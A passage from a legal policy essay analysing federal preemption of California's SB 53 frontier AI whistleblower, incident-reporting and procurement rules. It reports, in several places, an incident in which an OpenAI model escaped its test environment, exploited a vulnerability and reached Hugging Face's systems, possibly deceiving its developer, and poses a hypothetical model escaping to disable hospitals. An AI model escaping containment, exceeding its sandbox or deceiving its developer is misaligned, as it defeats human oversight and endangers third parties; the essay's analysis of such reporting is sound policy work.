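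The ban should also do fairly well under the effect test, at least when an employee seeks money. A court order could be harder to defend. Suppose a developer suspends an engineer's access to model weights, citing security, and a judge orders it to restore her job and her access while her case continues. That order would directly affect a security decision, and the developer could cite the Minnesota discrimination case, where the central issue was a nuclear worker's access to protected areas. A judge could reduce this risk by ordering the developer to keep paying her instead.

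The duty to run a reporting channel is less like the claim in *English*, because it applies even if the company has never punished anyone. It determines how warnings about catastrophic risk reach the people in charge and requires the company to account for what it does about them. SB 53's list of topics for a safety framework includes internal governance and responding to critical safety incidents. A reporting channel would fit easily under either, so it looks like part of how a developer manages risk.

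California could argue that anonymity prevents retaliation, since a company can't easily punish someone it can't identify. That is a good employment reason for an anonymous inbox, but it doesn't explain why directors must see the reports every quarter. California could also argue that requiring the channel doesn't force companies to adopt any particular safeguard, so it affects safety decisions only indirectly. A court might accept that argument, or it might strike down the channel and leave the ban on retaliation in force.

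A federal field defined by subject would produce a similar split. If Congress reserved frontier model development to the federal government, a ban on retaliation would still mainly regulate the employment relationship. Illinois lost a somewhat similar argument in *Gade* when it called its hazardous-waste licenses a precondition to employment. But those licenses controlled who could do dangerous work and how much training they needed, and a retaliation ban controls neither. The reporting channel would be more vulnerable to preemption if the federal field included how a developer handles risk internally.

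### A dangerous test that breaks no law

A state could rely instead on a whistleblower law that covers employers generally, as California and New York both have. California Labor Code section 1102.5 protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the information reported shows a violation of law. New York Labor Law section 740 goes further by also protecting an employee who reasonably believes that an employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the activity is legal. According to Sayidali and colleagues, most state laws protect only reports of legal violations, and New York's is the exception.

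The difference matters because many of the AI risks that worry employees are not illegal. Sayidali and colleagues cite "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a June 2024 public letter by 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The signers objected that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because the dangers they feared were not illegal.

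Suppose an engineer maintains the computers that a large frontier developer uses to test its models. The company plans to use an internet-connected machine to test whether an unreleased model can break into computer networks. She has technical evidence that the model could escape and disable hospital systems. No law forbids the test, and the company's published safety framework allows it. She warns her manager, and the company fires her.

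Sayidali and colleagues also describe a similar but real incident, in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. The model exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

If the engineer works in California, section 1102.5 probably doesn't protect her, because she reported a danger rather than a violation. SB 53 probably doesn't either, because she maintains computers rather than managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Even a colleague on the risk team would need reasonable cause to think the danger was catastrophic, and a hospital outage might not be severe enough.

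If she works in New York, she has a good claim under section 740. The company could argue that the danger was too speculative to be "specific", since nobody knew whether the model would escape or which hospital it might reach. She would point to her technical evidence and the internet connection. She would not have to identify a law that the test broke or show that 50 people might be hurt.

If the company had promised in its framework never to run such a test on a connected machine, the test would violate California law, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Section 1102.5 would then protect the engineer for reporting it. SB 53 expressly preserves that protection for employees whom its own whistleblower chapter doesn't cover.

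The engineer could lose this protection even if federal law left section 1102.5 alone. If Congress preempted SB 53's framework duty, breaking the promise would no longer violate it, and the engineer would need to find another law that the test broke. A similar federal duty would preserve the protection, because section 1102.5 also covers reports of federal violations. Illinois's amendment to its general Whistleblower Act has the same weakness, because it depends on a violation of the state's AI law. New York's protection for reports of danger doesn't depend on a violation of another statute.

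California could therefore protect AI whistleblowers more securely by amending section 1102.5 to cover reports of substantial and specific dangers at any employer. The amendment would apply to far more employees than SB 53's chapter, would not require a catastrophic risk, and would be much closer to the general rule in *English*. A developer could still object to a particular remedy, such as an order to restore access to model weights, but would have difficulty arguing that the whole law was about frontier AI.

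Whistleblower protection is unusual because a general law that never mentions AI can still protect an engineer who reports how a frontier model performed on a weapons test. A general disclosure law could not require developers to disclose that result, because it has to leave out questions that only frontier developers can answer.

### If Congress creates its own remedy

A federal law protecting AI whistleblowers might seem to leave no room for state remedies. The leading proposal, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, violations of federal law related to AI, or a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people at the company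 with power to act.

A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor and could go to federal court if the secretary had not decided within 180 days. A worker who won would get reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs. No employment contract could waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill on May 15, 2025, with cosponsors from both parties. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, updated on June 5, 2026, listed no action after the bill was referred to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day it was introduced. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill. Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August that the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of reaching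 a vote. The FRONTIER Act does not address whistleblowers.

If the whistleblower bill became law, a developer facing a state claim could argue that Congress had chosen exactly the remedy it wanted. General Electric made the same argument about section 210, and the lower courts accepted it for three reasons. Blackmun rejected each one:

- Section 210 denied its remedy to workers who deliberately caused a safety violation. Blackmun replied that this limited only the federal remedy. The administrative law judge had also found that English did not deliberately commit a violation.
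- It didn't generally allow the secretary to award punitive damages, which English wanted under state law. Blackmun replied that a state claim is not ordinarily preempted just because it imposes more liability than federal law.
- It set short deadlines, and workers who could sue later under state law might not bother with a federal complaint, leaving federal agencies unaware of hazards. Blackmun saw some force in this. But he noted that many retaliation cases begin with a report to a federal agency, which then already knows about the hazard, and he thought it speculative that workers would give up their federal remedy.

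He wrote that even a detailed federal enforcement scheme ordinarily "does not by itself imply pre-emption of state remedies". A court has to find some special feature of the federal law that is incompatible with the state claim, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act has no obvious one. It has no clause displacing state law, though it has no savings clause either. Like section 210, it sends complaints to the Labor Department, but its time limits are longer, so a developer would have less basis for arguing that Congress wanted every dispute settled quickly.

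State remedies would still matter if the bill passed. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but point out that its definition of a violation covers only federal law. An employee who reported that a developer had broken SB 53 might therefore have no federal claim. They also object to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", because a company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, even a cosmetic one. The engineer fired immediately after her first warning could face another problem, since the company might say it had not had time to respond. Section 740 would not require her to show anything about the company's response.

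Some federal employment laws broadly displace state remedies. General Electric cited one of them, the National Labor Relations Act, which governs unions and collective bargaining. Blackmun distinguished it because it regulates labor relations comprehensively, from the start of union organizing to the final contract, and because Congress had thought that state courts and legislatures could not produce a coherent policy. Supporters of the AI bill complain about a "patchwork" of state laws, and a developer arguing for preemption could quote them. But the bill creates a remedy for one kind of retaliation in one industry, so it is much closer to section 210 than to the National Labor Relations Act.

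*English* would help states little if Congress expressly displaced state whistleblower remedies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, combines a federal whistleblower remedy with a clause preempting state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. But the draft spares generally applicable laws and common-law remedies, so Vera English's claim would have survived, and section 740 very likely would too. SB 53's chapter applies only to frontier developers, so California would have to show that protecting those developers' employees from retaliation is not a way of regulating model development.

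## Incident reporting as emergency planning or consumer notice

Vera English's claim survived preemption because it concerned her employer's treatment of her rather than the uranium. SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents has no comparable subject apart from the hazard, since the report goes to a government office and describes that hazard. The report may also concern a model that no customer has used, which is why SB 53 requires developers to state whether an incident involved internal use.

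California officials have also described the duty as a safety measure. The Governor of California's signing announcement (2025) lists incident reporting under "Safety" and whistleblower protection under "Accountability". The governor's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes SB 53 as addressing "frontier AI trust and safety". In November, the governor's office promised "mandatory safety standards and oversight" in the full headline of *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). A court might give little weight to officials' statements after the legislature voted, but SB 53's own findings also justify incident reporting on public safety grounds.

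*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes a somewhat different aim, generating evidence about AI risks for future policy. That account is plausible, but it wouldn't help California much if federal law occupied the field, because the evidence would still be about risk and the state would have less policy left to make with it.

### Washington's oil tanker rules

In 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than 11 million gallons of crude oil. Washington State, which receives much of its oil by sea through Puget Sound, responded with its own tanker rules. The appendix to the Supreme Court's later opinion lists sixteen of them, including rules on crew drills and towing equipment.

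A Washington State rule required tanker operators to report collisions, groundings, near misses, fires, steering failures and oil spills. It applied to any tanker that eventually entered the state's waters and covered incidents anywhere in the world during the previous five years. Each report had to give the known causes, the steps taken to prevent a repeat and the other government agencies that had received a report. Washington therefore expected some operators to report the same incident to more than one agency.

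Intertanko, a trade association whose members owned or operated more than 2,000 tankers, sued. The trial judge upheld all the rules it challenged, and the Ninth Circuit upheld all but one. A unanimous Supreme Court reversed in *United States v. Locke* (2000). Justice Kennedy held that federal law preempted four of the rules, including the one on casualty reports, and sent the others back to the lower courts.

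Three of the four rules concerned crew training, English proficiency and the number of people on watch. They fell within a field defined by subject, because Congress had told the Coast Guard to regulate the operation, staffing and crew qualifications of tankers, among other things. Kennedy handled casualty reports separately, under another federal statute that required the Coast Guard to prescribe "the marine casualties to be reported and the manner of reporting". He concluded that Congress meant the Coast Guard's rules to be the only source of a vessel's reporting duties on the matters Washington's rule covered.

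Kennedy didn't say which kind of preemption this was. He asked whether a second set of reports was consistent with Congress's aim of a workable, uniform system. That sounds like conflict preemption, but the result was the same as if Congress had reserved a small field for casualty reports. Congress might therefore displace SB 53's incident reports without reserving all of frontier AI safety. It might only need to tell one federal agency to decide which incidents developers report and how. This is a realistic possibility because the FRONTIER Act has its own incident-reporting clause.

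Washington argued that its rule was valid because it resembled the federal requirements. Kennedy called this "an incorrect statement of the law". He cited an 1859 decision that Alabama could not demand information that shipowners already had to give the federal government under oath. He also thought Washington's rule significantly burdened operators, who faced added costs and the risk of breaking it innocently. Frontier developers could make a similar complaint, since California's reporting deadline differs from New York's and Illinois's.

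Washington also relied on two savings clauses in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. One let states impose additional requirements "relating to the discharge, or substantial threat of a discharge, of oil", which seems broad enough to cover a report of a collision or a spill. But Congress had put both clauses in the part of the act about liability and compensation, and had dealt with casualty reports in another part. Kennedy held that the clauses preserved only state laws on liability and financial responsibility and didn't change the effect of the earlier tanker statutes. A state negotiating over a federal AI bill should therefore not assume that a clause preserving state liability law would also preserve state incident reporting rules.

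### A presumption that depends on history

The Ninth Circuit had started by presuming that Congress does not mean to displace the states' historic powers. Kennedy rejected that starting point. The presumption comes from a sentence in *Rice* that begins "So we start with the assumption", and he pointed out that "so" refers to the previous sentence, which describes a field that states had traditionally occupied. The federal government had regulated shipping since the First Congress passed a law on vessels in 1789, so the presumption did not help Washington State.

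Federal regulation of frontier AI has no comparable history. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers events through June 2026, describes the federal approach as still mostly voluntary. A June executive order set up a voluntary framework for early government access to models, and a federal AI center had signed testing agreements with several developers. The main exception was a June 12 export control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using two Anthropic models. A court that read *Locke* literally would have difficulty finding a long federal presence in that record.

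A developer could argue that states haven't regulated frontier models for long either, since SB 53 took effect only in 2026. The history would favor the federal government if the court asked who has traditionally dealt with weapons proliferation and national security, but California if it asked who has traditionally dealt with accidents that hurt people. Washington State faced the same problem. States have long protected their shores from pollution, but Kennedy treated Washington's rules as regulation of national and international maritime commerce.

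California has the stronger argument for now, but that might not matter. The presumption helps a court interpret an unclear statute. If Congress gave one agency control of AI incident reports in words as direct as those of the casualty statute, the newness of federal AI regulation would give California little protection.

### An escape that California didn't count

Even without preemption, SB 53's incident list covers little. One example is the breach in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that three of the four kinds of incident on the list require actual harm, and that this breach injured nobody.

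Only the fourth kind, deception of the developer, might have applied. Arnold and Llerena think the models may have deceived OpenAI, although the models may simply have used every available means of solving the task. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to test hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests probably didn't apply. The hardest requirement to meet was that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The article appeared soon after the breach, when the public knew few details.

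At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson later said that SB 53 was not meant to require a report for every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The state attorney general announced an investigation.

A state rewriting the duty would therefore have to consider which incidents on the current list it would lose and whether it could add incidents like this one. The table compares the current list with an emergency notice limited to danger within the state, an ordinary data-breach law and an ordinary workplace injury rule.

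| Incident on SB 53's list | Emergency notice | Data-breach notice | Workplace injury report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with or theft of model weights that causes death or injury | If people in the state are still in danger | Only if someone also took personal data | Only if a worker was seriously hurt or killed on the job |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | If people in the state are still in danger | Only if someone also took personal data | Only if a worker was seriously hurt or killed on the job |
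| Loss of control that causes death or injury | If people in the state are still in danger | Only if someone also took personal data | Only if a worker was seriously hurt or killed on the job |
| Deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | Rarely, since usually nobody is in immediate danger | Almost never | Almost never |

### Reports for emergency planners

Emergency planning fits the existing text best. SB 53 sends incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), and according to its findings, reporting lets the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" to a threat. Cal OES's reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. Under the statute that created the center, as published by Counsel Stack, its main job is to make cyber incidents rarer and less serious when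 they threaten computer networks, critical infrastructure or the economy in California. In August, the Governor of California (2026) told agencies to add an AI Cyber Defense Program to the center, with incident response among its tasks.

Congress has sometimes wanted states to receive reports like these. The federal Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 requires companies to notify state and local emergency planners when they release certain hazardous chemicals, and it expressly leaves state law in force. California could argue that someone in the state needs to know about an AI danger because a federal AI agency can't evacuate a building in Sacramento.

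That argument shows why the state needs the information, but it doesn't give the state a purpose other than safety. If Congress reserved protection against catastrophic risk for the federal government, preparing for a catastrophe would be hard to distinguish from protecting people against one. California could say that it only wanted to respond to harm and that prevention was the federal agency's job. That distinction is reasonable for a report of injuries that need an emergency response, but much weaker for a report that a model has deceived its developer, because there is usually no harm to respond to yet and the report is useful mainly for preventing something worse.

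Framing incident reporting as emergency planning would help a state more if Congress reserved the regulation of frontier model development to the federal government, because responding to an accident is not part of developing a model. Even then, a developer could cite *Locke* against the state law if the federal statute also required an agency to collect incident reports.

SB 53's deadlines also complicate the case for treating incident reporting as emergency planning. The 24-hour notice of an imminent danger looks like an emergency rule because it goes to the appropriate police or public safety agency. The 15-day report looks more like something for a regulator. An emergency planner can still learn from a report that arrives two weeks later, but a developer would ask why a law about emergencies allows so much time.

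California might rewrite the duty using *Locke* as a guide. Kennedy left room for state rules that addressed conditions particular to local waters and had little effect elsewhere, such as requiring tug escorts for certain tankers in Puget Sound. Washington's casualty rule applied to incidents anywhere in the world, and SB 53 has no geographic limit either. California could instead require companies in any industry to notify the Office of Emergency Services when they learn that their computer systems pose an imminent danger to people or critical infrastructure in the state.

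Such a law would be generally applicable and have an obvious local purpose. But Kennedy found room for local rules in a particular part of the tanker statute, so the analogy depends on Congress leaving similar room in an AI statute. The law would not cover most deception incidents or any accident that was already over. It would have covered the Hugging Face breach only if the agents had threatened something like a hospital or a power grid.

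### Notice to affected customers

California passed the first state data-breach law in 2002, and every state now has one. California's law, Civil Code section 1798.82, requires businesses to notify California residents when an unauthorized person acquires their unencrypted personal information, such as Social Security numbers or medical records. A business that must notify more than 500 residents must also send a sample copy of the notice to the attorney general. These laws cover banks and shops as well as AI companies, and they exist so that people can protect themselves, for example by changing a password.

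SB 53's existing reports can't be presented as consumer notice, because the legislature chose to exempt them from the public records law. It found that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Customers also can't learn from the anonymized yearly summary which product had a problem.

California could instead rely on its data-breach law, which would be hard to describe as frontier AI regulation, but that law could miss some AI incidents. Model weights are not personal information, so a thief could copy an entire model without triggering a notice. A biological attack would mostly hurt people with no connection to the developer, and a model could deceive its developer without touching customer data.

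Breach laws also put the duty to notify on a different company. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agent used accounts at four outside services, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*. It used one account to relay its traffic and another to store data, and it only read the other two. If any of those accounts had held personal information, the business that owned the data, not OpenAI, would generally have had to notify the people affected. A company might also dispute whether an AI agent acting without instructions is an "unauthorized person".

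A state could write a broader notice law that requires any company selling software to tell its business customers when a security failure materially affects a product they use, and to send the attorney general a copy. That could cover the theft of a model's weights before anyone was hurt, which SB 53 does not cover. A hospital that had built a product on the model would want to know about the theft, because an attacker with the weights can take as long as they like to search for weaknesses. The law would also cover a deployed model that had evaded its developer's monitoring, if this made the product less reliable for customers.

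A consumer notice law would have to apply to software generally to get the full benefit of *Altria*. Even then, it would be more exposed to preemption than a ban on deception, because it would require companies to disclose information. Like other consumer laws, it would also not cover models that the developer uses only internally. Arnold and Llerena argue that those models deserve the most attention, since they are often more capable than the public ones and may run with fewer safeguards.

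### Workplace injury reports

Under California's ordinary workplace safety rules, employers must report a death or serious injury to the state regulator, Cal/OSHA, immediately and normally within eight hours of learning of it. Suppose a frontier model running laboratory equipment fails to stop when commanded and releases a toxic gas, and a technician is hospitalized. The laboratory would have to report the injury, just as it would if a broken valve had caused the leak.

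A federal AI statute would be unlikely to displace that rule, but the state might learn little about the model from the report. The duty to report falls on the technician's employer, which may not be the developer and may not know why the model failed. The rule also depends on where and how badly someone was hurt, so it would not cover an attack that killed only members of the public, a billion dollars in property damage, or nearly any case of a model deceiving its developer.

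A state might try to fill the gap by making frontier developers report dangerous model behavior as a workplace hazard. Developers could object under *Gade*, which held that a state law directly regulating workplace safety was preempted even though it also had another purpose. California has more room to regulate than Illinois had in that case because its federally approved workplace safety plan covers private employers. New York and Illinois have approved plans only for public employees. Even in California, a developer could argue that a rule about models deceiving their makers had little to do with workers and was really about frontier AI. Federal approval of a workplace safety plan wouldn't let the state regulate a different field reserved to the federal government.

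### Accepting a federal report instead

SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the state's incident-reporting rules. The substitute must also address catastrophic risk, and its requirements must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, but it doesn't have to require that California receive a copy of the reports.

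A developer that wants to use the federal rule declares this to the office. It then complies with the state's incident-reporting section to the extent that it meets the federal requirements. If it fails to meet them, it breaks California law, and a large developer could face the state's civil penalty. The arrangement lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or the office revokes the designation, which the office must do if the federal rule no longer qualifies.

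Filing one report instead of two would address much of the practical complaint in *Locke* about cost and innocent violations. If Congress set a federal floor or said nothing about state reporting, the single filing would be good evidence that the state and federal systems could work together.

The office can designate a federal rule as a substitute only if the rule is substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. If Congress chose a narrower list of incidents or a longer deadline, the federal rule might not qualify. If it didn't, developers would have to comply with both rules, and they would have their best argument for conflict preemption, because they could say that Congress had deliberately chosen the lighter burden. The office can also decline to designate a rule that qualifies, so developers can't count on the substitute.

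If federal law occupied the field, SB 53's substitution mechanism could weaken California's defense. In *Locke*, the Court rejected the argument that a state rule avoids preemption because it mirrors the federal one. SB 53 would also attach a state penalty to a federal reporting rule, much as the law struck down in *Arizona v. United States* did to a federal registration rule, and could do so even for federal guidance that was otherwise voluntary. California could answer that each developer chooses whether to use the substitute, whereas noncitizens in Arizona had no choice. But a developer that declined would still have to follow the state's own reporting rules, which federal law would also preempt.

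Accepting a federal report in place of a state one also weakens the emergency-planning defense. A state that needed incident reports to protect its residents would presumably not accept a federal report it might never see. The current text allows the federal substitute for both the 15-day report and the 24-hour notice to local authorities. California could fix this by allowing it only for the 15-day report.

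## Disclosure duties as conditions of state purchasing

State law imposes all the duties discussed so far. But states also buy AI models, and a state could ask for some of the same information in its purchasing contracts. Preemption generally doesn't apply when a state acts as a market participant, meaning as a buyer or owner rather than as a regulator. This could help a state however Congress defined a frontier safety field. Even if Congress defined the field by subject, so that a different purpose couldn't save a state rule, a state that is only buying something may not be making a rule at all.

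States can also use public money to change how companies behave, so courts are wary of purchasing policies that work like laws. The Supreme Court has distinguished such policies from ordinary purchasing in three unanimous decisions.

### A labor agreement for Boston Harbor

After a lawsuit over pollution in Boston Harbor, a federal court ordered the Massachusetts Water Resources Authority, a state agency, to clean up the harbor. The authority expected the work to cost $6.1 billion over ten years. The court required construction to proceed without interruption and made no allowance for labor disputes.

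The authority's project manager therefore negotiated an agreement with the building unions to cover the whole project. The unions promised not to strike for ten years. In return, contractors had to recognize them as the workers' only bargaining agent, hire mainly through union halls and require employees to join a union within seven days. The authority would give work only to bidders who accepted the agreement.

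An association of nonunion contractors sued, arguing that the National Labor Relations Act, the federal statute on unions, preempted the condition. A federal appeals court agreed by three votes to two, but the Supreme Court reversed in *Building & Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders & Contractors* (1993), usually called *Boston Harbor*.

In his opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Blackmun explained that preemption doctrines apply only to state regulation, and that a state doesn't regulate simply by managing its own property. A private owner could have insisted on the same agreement. Contractors who disliked it could either change their usual practice to win the work or look for other customers. Blackmun had no doubt that the authority was trying to finish the project quickly and cheaply, and he noted that the condition was "specifically tailored to one particular job".

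He also relied on the labor statute, which expressly allows such agreements in the construction industry. A state might not find similar support in a federal AI statute, which could easily have no provision on what buyers may ask of developers.

But a government's purchasing policy can cover more than one project. The Justice Department's Supreme Court brief in *Building and Construction v. Allbaugh* defends a 2002 appeals court ruling that upheld a president's order on such labor agreements. The order covered all federal and federally funded construction and barred agencies from requiring or forbidding the agreements.

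### Wisconsin's ban on repeat labor-law violators

Seven years before *Boston Harbor*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Wisconsin in *Wisconsin Department of Industry, Labor and Human Relations v. Gould Inc.* (1986), also in an opinion by Blackmun. The state kept a list of companies that had violated the National Labor Relations Act in three separate cases within five years, and barred its purchasing agents from buying from them for three years.

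Wisconsin listed Gould Inc. in 1982 because of violations by several of its divisions. None of the divisions was in Wisconsin, and Gould no longer owned any of them. The company had state contracts worth a little more than $10,000 and had bid on others worth about the same amount. Wisconsin also refused to buy other companies' products if they contained Gould components.

Wisconsin argued that it was only deciding how to spend its own money. Blackmun called this "a distinction without a difference", at least in this case, because the state had conceded that the law was meant to deter labor violations. Congress had charged a federal board with enforcing the labor statute, and the ban added a punishment the board could not impose. At least four other states had passed similar laws, and each new one weakened the board's control. He concluded that the ban was "tantamount to regulation".

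He didn't rule out every purchasing policy that touches on labor. Some might concern the federal scheme only slightly, and Congress might have left others to the states. But he wrote that nobody could plausibly defend Wisconsin's ban as a response to the state's purchasing needs or local economic needs. The ban applied automatically, whatever the state was buying and however well the company had performed. The small sums involved didn't help Wisconsin's case, so a state probably can't defend an AI purchasing rule by pointing out how little it spends.

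### The Port of Los Angeles and its truckers

A government can lose the protection of the market-participant rule if it enforces its contracts like laws, even when it has a good business reason for their terms. The Port of Los Angeles wanted to expand, but neighborhood and environmental groups had held up its plans for almost ten years over concerns about traffic and pollution. To win them over, the port wrote an agreement for the trucking companies that carried its cargo. The agreement required each company, among other things, to display a phone number for complaints on a placard on its trucks and to file an off-street parking plan.

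The port then made it a crime for its terminal operators to admit a truck whose company hadn't signed, punishable by a fine of up to $500 or up to six months in jail.

A federal statute preempts state and local provisions "having the force and effect of law" that relate to a trucking company's prices, routes or services. In the Supreme Court's *American Trucking Associations, Inc. v. City of Los Angeles* (2013), Justice Kagan agreed with the Port of Los Angeles that those words do not cover ordinary government contracts. She also assumed that the port had acted for business reasons. But federal law preempted the port's placard and parking terms because the port had backed them with criminal penalties, "the hammer of the criminal law", which no private landlord can do. This was so even though the penalties fell on the terminal operators instead of the truckers.

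A state therefore couldn't make developers accept its contract terms by punishing hospitals or banks for using models from developers that hadn't accepted them. It probably also couldn't attach SB 53's civil penalties to a contract promise. The port case involved criminal penalties, but a private customer can't impose a million-dollar civil penalty on its supplier either.

Kagan didn't decide whether a preemption clause without the words "force and effect of law" would reach a state's purchases. That question would matter for AI if Congress displaced every state "requirement" on frontier developers, because a challenger could argue that a contract term is a requirement too. An express exception for state procurement, which some federal AI proposals include, would remove much of that doubt.

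### Telling a purchase from a regulation

The three decisions suggest a working test of whether a condition serves the state's own purchase or governs how the supplier behaves everywhere. Massachusetts wanted labor peace on a project it was paying for, whereas Wisconsin wanted companies to obey labor law even in places where the state bought nothing.

A state would have good evidence that a condition serves its purchase if private buyers of the same product ask for similar terms. Other governments' contracts might also be evidence. The law firm Wiley's *California’s AI Executive Order Establishes New Trust and Safety Procurement Standards* mentions that the federal government has been drafting AI clauses for its own supply contracts. The condition should apply only to what the state is buying. If the supplier breaks it, the state should use a customer's remedies, such as withholding payment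 or ending the contract.

The test doesn't settle every case. Kagan acknowledged that the line between regulating and buying "has soft edges", and a condition that serves a purchase can also change what the supplier does for everyone else. If a developer improves its tests to satisfy one state agency, all its customers may benefit. That side effect shouldn't turn an ordinary contract into regulation, but the contract looks more like Wisconsin's ban if the state announces the side effect as its goal.

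### Three clauses in one contract

Suppose Congress has reserved frontier AI safety to the federal government and has made no exception for state procurement. California's Department of Motor Vehicles wants to buy a model to answer drivers' questions, and it proposes three clauses:

- The developer must give the department its test results for the model that the department is buying.
- The developer must promptly notify the department of incidents that affect the department's use of that model.
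- The developer must publish and follow a safety framework for all of its models.

The clause on test results would probably survive, but its strength depends on what the agency is buying the model to do. Any careful buyer would want to know how often the model invents a licensing rule or can be tricked into revealing a driver's records. The department would have more trouble explaining why it needs to know whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. A state laboratory that planned to use the same model in pathogen research would have a much better reason to ask.

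The department needs to read the results before it signs the contract, but it doesn't need the developer to publish them. A clause requiring publication would be easier to challenge because it would serve other customers and researchers more than the department. Outsiders might still get some of the results through the state's public records law, although the developer would probably claim that they were trade secrets.

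Unlike a consumer disclosure law, a purchasing clause can require a new test without forcing every seller to run it. The department can ask the seller to include the test in its price, or test the model itself before buying. A developer that doesn't want to cooperate can decline the contract and keep selling to everyone else in California.

The incident clause is also in a strong position, and it could cover more than failures in the department's own system. If someone stole the model's weights from the developer, the department would have as much reason to want a warning as any business customer. It could reasonably ask for notice within a day, much sooner than the 15 days SB 53 usually allows.

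But the clause wouldn't normally cover an unreleased model that broke out of a test environment, since the department doesn't use that model. The state would also weaken its position if it required every agency to forward its notices to the Office of Emergency Services so the office could track AI dangers in general, because that would look like an attempt to rebuild SB 53's reporting system through contracts.

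The framework clause is the weakest, and federal law would probably preempt it. It covers models that the department isn't buying, including ones the developer never sells. The state could argue that a supplier's general practices affect the quality of each product, so a careful buyer looks at the whole company. That is a better argument than Wisconsin had, since Wisconsin was punishing Gould for the conduct of divisions Gould no longer owned. But the kind of framework SB 53 requires mostly addresses mass casualties and loss of control, which have little to do with answering questions about driver's licenses.

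The state could also point out that a private company may refuse to buy from a developer whose safety policies it dislikes. Blackmun addressed that argument in *Boston Harbor*, writing that a private company that boycotts a supplier over labor policy is in a sense trying to regulate it, but that the Supremacy Clause limits states, not private conduct.

The department could improve its chances of avoiding preemption by asking only for a description of the safeguards on the model it is buying, and by scoring that description alongside price and performance instead of automatically rejecting any developer without a framework. It should be especially careful if the federal statute required safety frameworks, because a state rule against buying from developers that had broken that requirement would be almost the same as Wisconsin's ban.

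### What California asks of AI suppliers

California has started to write AI conditions for its suppliers, but they don't yet resemble SB 53. The State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on March 30, gave two state departments 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies that want state contracts. Companies would "attest to and explain" their policies and safeguards against misuse of their technology. The order lists three concerns in particular:

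- illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material
- models that show harmful bias
- violations of civil rights and civil liberties, including unlawful surveillance

California's Executive Order N-5-26 doesn't mention catastrophic risk, test results or incident notices. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom signs executive order establishing AI vendor certification and procurement framework* (2026) calls the order "legally modest" because the departments only had to recommend certifications that the state may adopt. Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) adds that the order lacks the force of law and doesn't tell agencies to reopen existing contracts. The departments' 120-day deadline passed in late July, but California does not appear to have published the certifications by early December.

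Parts of the order would be awkward for California in a preemption case. Its preamble describes procurement as one of the most powerful tools governments have to "shape market behavior", whereas Blackmun's opinion in *Boston Harbor* described a market participant as having no interest in setting policy. The Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026) quotes Newsom promising to use "every tool we have" to make companies protect people's rights. The certifications might also cover a company's policies in general, since the order doesn't limit them to the products the state buys.

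California would do better to justify careful purchasing as a way to protect the government's own use of AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) gives this reason when it calls procurement "the first line of defense for responsible AI in the public sector".

The order also asks for recommendations on keeping state agencies from contracting with companies that courts have found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. Such a rule would resemble Wisconsin's ban, because it would penalize a company for past violations that may have nothing to do with the contract. It wouldn't necessarily be preempted, since *Gould* depended on Congress having given one federal board control over labor violations. But if Congress gave a federal agency similar control over frontier AI safety, California couldn't safely extend the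 rule to developers that had broken federal safety rules.

California's current buying procedure puts most of the safety paperwork on the state. The California Department of Technology's *New Statewide Integrated Technology IT Shared Services (SITeS) Contract Process* sets up statewide contracts for AI tools that do ordinary office work. Before buying one, an agency under the governor's authority must complete a risk assessment form. If the use is low-risk, the agency can keep the form on file and make the purchase, but if the risk is moderate or high, it must send the form to the Department of Technology and wait for a review. Cities and counties can use the same contracts and are encouraged, but not required, to assess the risks.

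California also hasn't relied on purchasing for its next steps on frontier safety. In September, the governor asked for recommendations on changing state law, including requiring large developers to host independent verifiers in their laboratories and broadening the definition of critical safety incidents. The recommendations the governor announced in November call for safety standards set by the state and for power to order the shutdown of a dangerous model. As a buyer, a state could ask for the right to switch off its own copy of a model, but only a regulator can order a developer to shut a model down for everyone.

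### What a developer would agree to

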